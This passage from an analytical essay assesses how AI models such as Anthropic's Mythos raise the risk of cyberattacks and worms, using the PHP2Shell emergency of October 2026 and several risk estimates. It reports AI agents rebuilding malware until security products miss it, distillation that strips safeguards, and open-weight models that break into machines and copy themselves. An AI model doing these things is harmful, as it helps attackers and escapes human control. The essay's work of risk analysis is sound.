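Anthropic's tests at the time showed a sudden improvement. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos produced 181. Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and, without human help, wrote an exploit that gave full remote control of servers running its file-sharing service. This exploit needed no user action and had most of the properties of an elite exploit, but far fewer than 10 million machines run that service.

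Anthropic also reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find such flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is close to the scenario. But people who work at an AI company are not typical of professional hackers, and most exploits are well below the elite standard.

Nobody appears to have run the study the scenario requires. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has reached the threshold, because Anthropic has not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They have not examined Mythos's exploits in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would reach the threshold.

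The known cases of misuse fit this view. All the cyberattacks in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved weaker models than Mythos. In a separate case, somebody illicitly distilled one of the strongest models by training another model on its answers. Distillation could pass on some of the skill without the safeguards. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so these cases don't show what hackers do with models they run themselves.

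Without restrictions, the strongest models could probably bring a quarter of professional hackers to this level, but those hackers can't yet use them freely. This protection may not last long, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. In published tests, open-weight models have broken into machines and copied themselves, but mostly by using easy or planted weaknesses, so the tests don't show whether any open-weight model can already build an elite exploit.

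### Attack, defence and slow patching

Halstead and Righetti assume that defenders gain nothing from AI when they calculate the added risk. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because software makers can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, even before releasing the software. But attackers need only one good flaw, and computer owners take time to install patches.

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used mathematical models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) to compare how automation helps attackers and defenders. They found that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either.

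A simple calculation shows why. A patch reveals what its maker changed, so attackers can study it to build an exploit for machines that don't have it yet. This table gives the share of machines still without the patch when the exploit is ready:

| Time until half of machines have the patch | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 98% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 79% |
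| 1 day | almost none | 50% |

If AI cuts the time between a patch's release and a working exploit from 30 days to one, it nearly doubles the number of machines still vulnerable to the exploit where patching is slow. Where patching is fairly fast, it leaves many machines vulnerable when very few would have been otherwise. Using AI to write the patch a week sooner doesn't change these figures, because they depend on the time since the patch's release. An earlier patch helps only if attackers already know about the flaw.

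In 2025 Lohn reviewed a much wider set of arguments and listed 44 ways in which AI could change cyber conflict. He concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer about whether AI helps attack or defence more. For worms, the answer probably changes over time. Old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and makers who search thoroughly with AI may eventually remove most of the ones a worm could use. Until then, AI will reveal flaws faster than makers can fix them and owners can install the fixes. Devices whose makers no longer issue patches will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces them.

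AI also weakens defences that recognise known malware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's tools, then rebuilt the tools until the products no longer detected them. The author of an AI-assisted worm could do the same before releasing it. After release, however, a security company that learns to recognise one copy can block the rest.

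### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit raised it in 2024. Work on a fix kept stalling, partly because every solution risked breaking other software and partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Then a review by AI companies in August 2026 raised the alarm. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, the security company Calif had used AI to build working exploits. The decisive step was therefore turning a seemingly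 harmless flaw into an exploit, which AI models did badly in 2025.

The largest web hosts received the fixes before the public did. On the day of the public release, companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline as a precaution. OpenAI claimed that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). That may be wrong, because Amazon found that somebody had tried the exploit on one of its decoy servers for attracting hackers on October 17, four days before the release (Tsai 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

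*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out, while the security company Wiz, which Tsai also quotes, saw only a limited number of attempts. The two reports may be compatible, because a hacker can create a lot of activity by scanning a million servers without breaking into any of them. At least one attack had succeeded by October 24, but against another decoy. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October.

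The main reason seems to be that the flaws were hard to exploit. In a post from the second week, the security commentator Sanabria wrote that none of the public exploits appeared to work, and that the two companies with working ones had kept them private. Tsai links to one possible explanation, which is that the attacker's requests have to reach the same slot on the server. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. The exploit for BlueKeep, a 2019 Windows flaw, was also too unreliable for a worm.

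Real break-ins followed. On October 25, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers. Some belonged to a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, instead counts 24 firewalls and says the attackers had targets in four countries.

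PHP2Shell alone gives an attacker only the limited permissions of the web software, so these attackers combined it with a second exploit that gave them full control. Together the two did most of what an elite exploit does, and the attackers had them working within days of the fixes. This is the closest public case to the scenario that worries Halstead and Righetti. But the attackers may have worked for a state, it is unclear how much the AI helped, and the 25 servers involved are far fewer than in an outbreak.

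The fixes didn't end the problem either. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route. On December 3, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that no large worm had followed.

The emergency is moderately encouraging for defenders. Whittaker attributes the outcome to the early delivery of fixes to large hosts and to luck, since the flaws were very hard to exploit. Early delivery would also limit a worm, because it reduces the number of vulnerable machines before attackers learn of the flaw. But many home routers and office storage devices also run PHP, and their owners rarely update them.

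The PHP case is also relevant to a policy that Halstead and Righetti asked about, which would give vetted defenders a powerful model four months before its open-weight release. The median respondent in both groups thought this would reduce the risk of worms, but several doubted that four months was enough. PHP's developers needed about two months to get from the alarm in August to the fixes, with help from large companies. A newly released model could lead to similar alarms in thousands of projects at once. Many of these projects have few developers, and Whittaker reports that even PHP is receiving more bug reports without gaining contributors.

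Respondents also considered keeping models closed and training them to refuse harmful requests. They expected this to hinder less skilled attackers but do little against sophisticated ones. This partial protection is still valuable against worms, because the AI scenario mainly involves the thousands of moderately skilled hackers who can't build elite exploits today.

### Other estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack and divides each into steps. For each kind of attack, it estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. It ties these estimates to AI models' scores on standard hacking tests, so anyone can update them when a better AI model appears.

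This approach avoids one of the GovAI model's main faults by treating the number of attackers as a separate quantity. But success on a hacking test is a poor predictor of success against a defended company, so SaferAI had to use judgement to connect the two. Some of that judgement came from AI models simulating experts, which adds little independent evidence. SaferAI found that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and extends their reach. It didn't estimate the chance of another NotPetya, so its figures can't confirm or refute GovAI's.

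The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international panel of researchers published in February, gives no estimate of yearly damage. It concluded that it was still uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The report predates Mythos and the PHP emergency, but neither has settled that question.

Insurance models provide a rough check on the survey's starting points. Guy Carpenter estimated the 1-in-100-year insured loss from a single event in the United States at $9.9 billion. If insurers paid a third of the total cost, as they did for NotPetya, the chance of an event causing about $30 billion or more of damage would be 1% per year. At a tail exponent of 0.7, damage of $10 billion or more would be about twice as likely, or 2% per year. This estimate covers every kind of cyber event, but only in the United States. The superforecasters' implied 5% for a worm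 anywhere in the world is of the same order, while the experts' 14% is much higher.

If the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm is now 2% to 5%, and the respondents are right that AI at the survey's threshold would triple it, the chance would rise to between 6% and 15%, or one such worm every 7 to 17 years on average. This range is more defensible than the experts' 41%, but it depends on a multiplier that about 20 people guessed in 2025, and it puts no upper limit on the cost of the worst worms.
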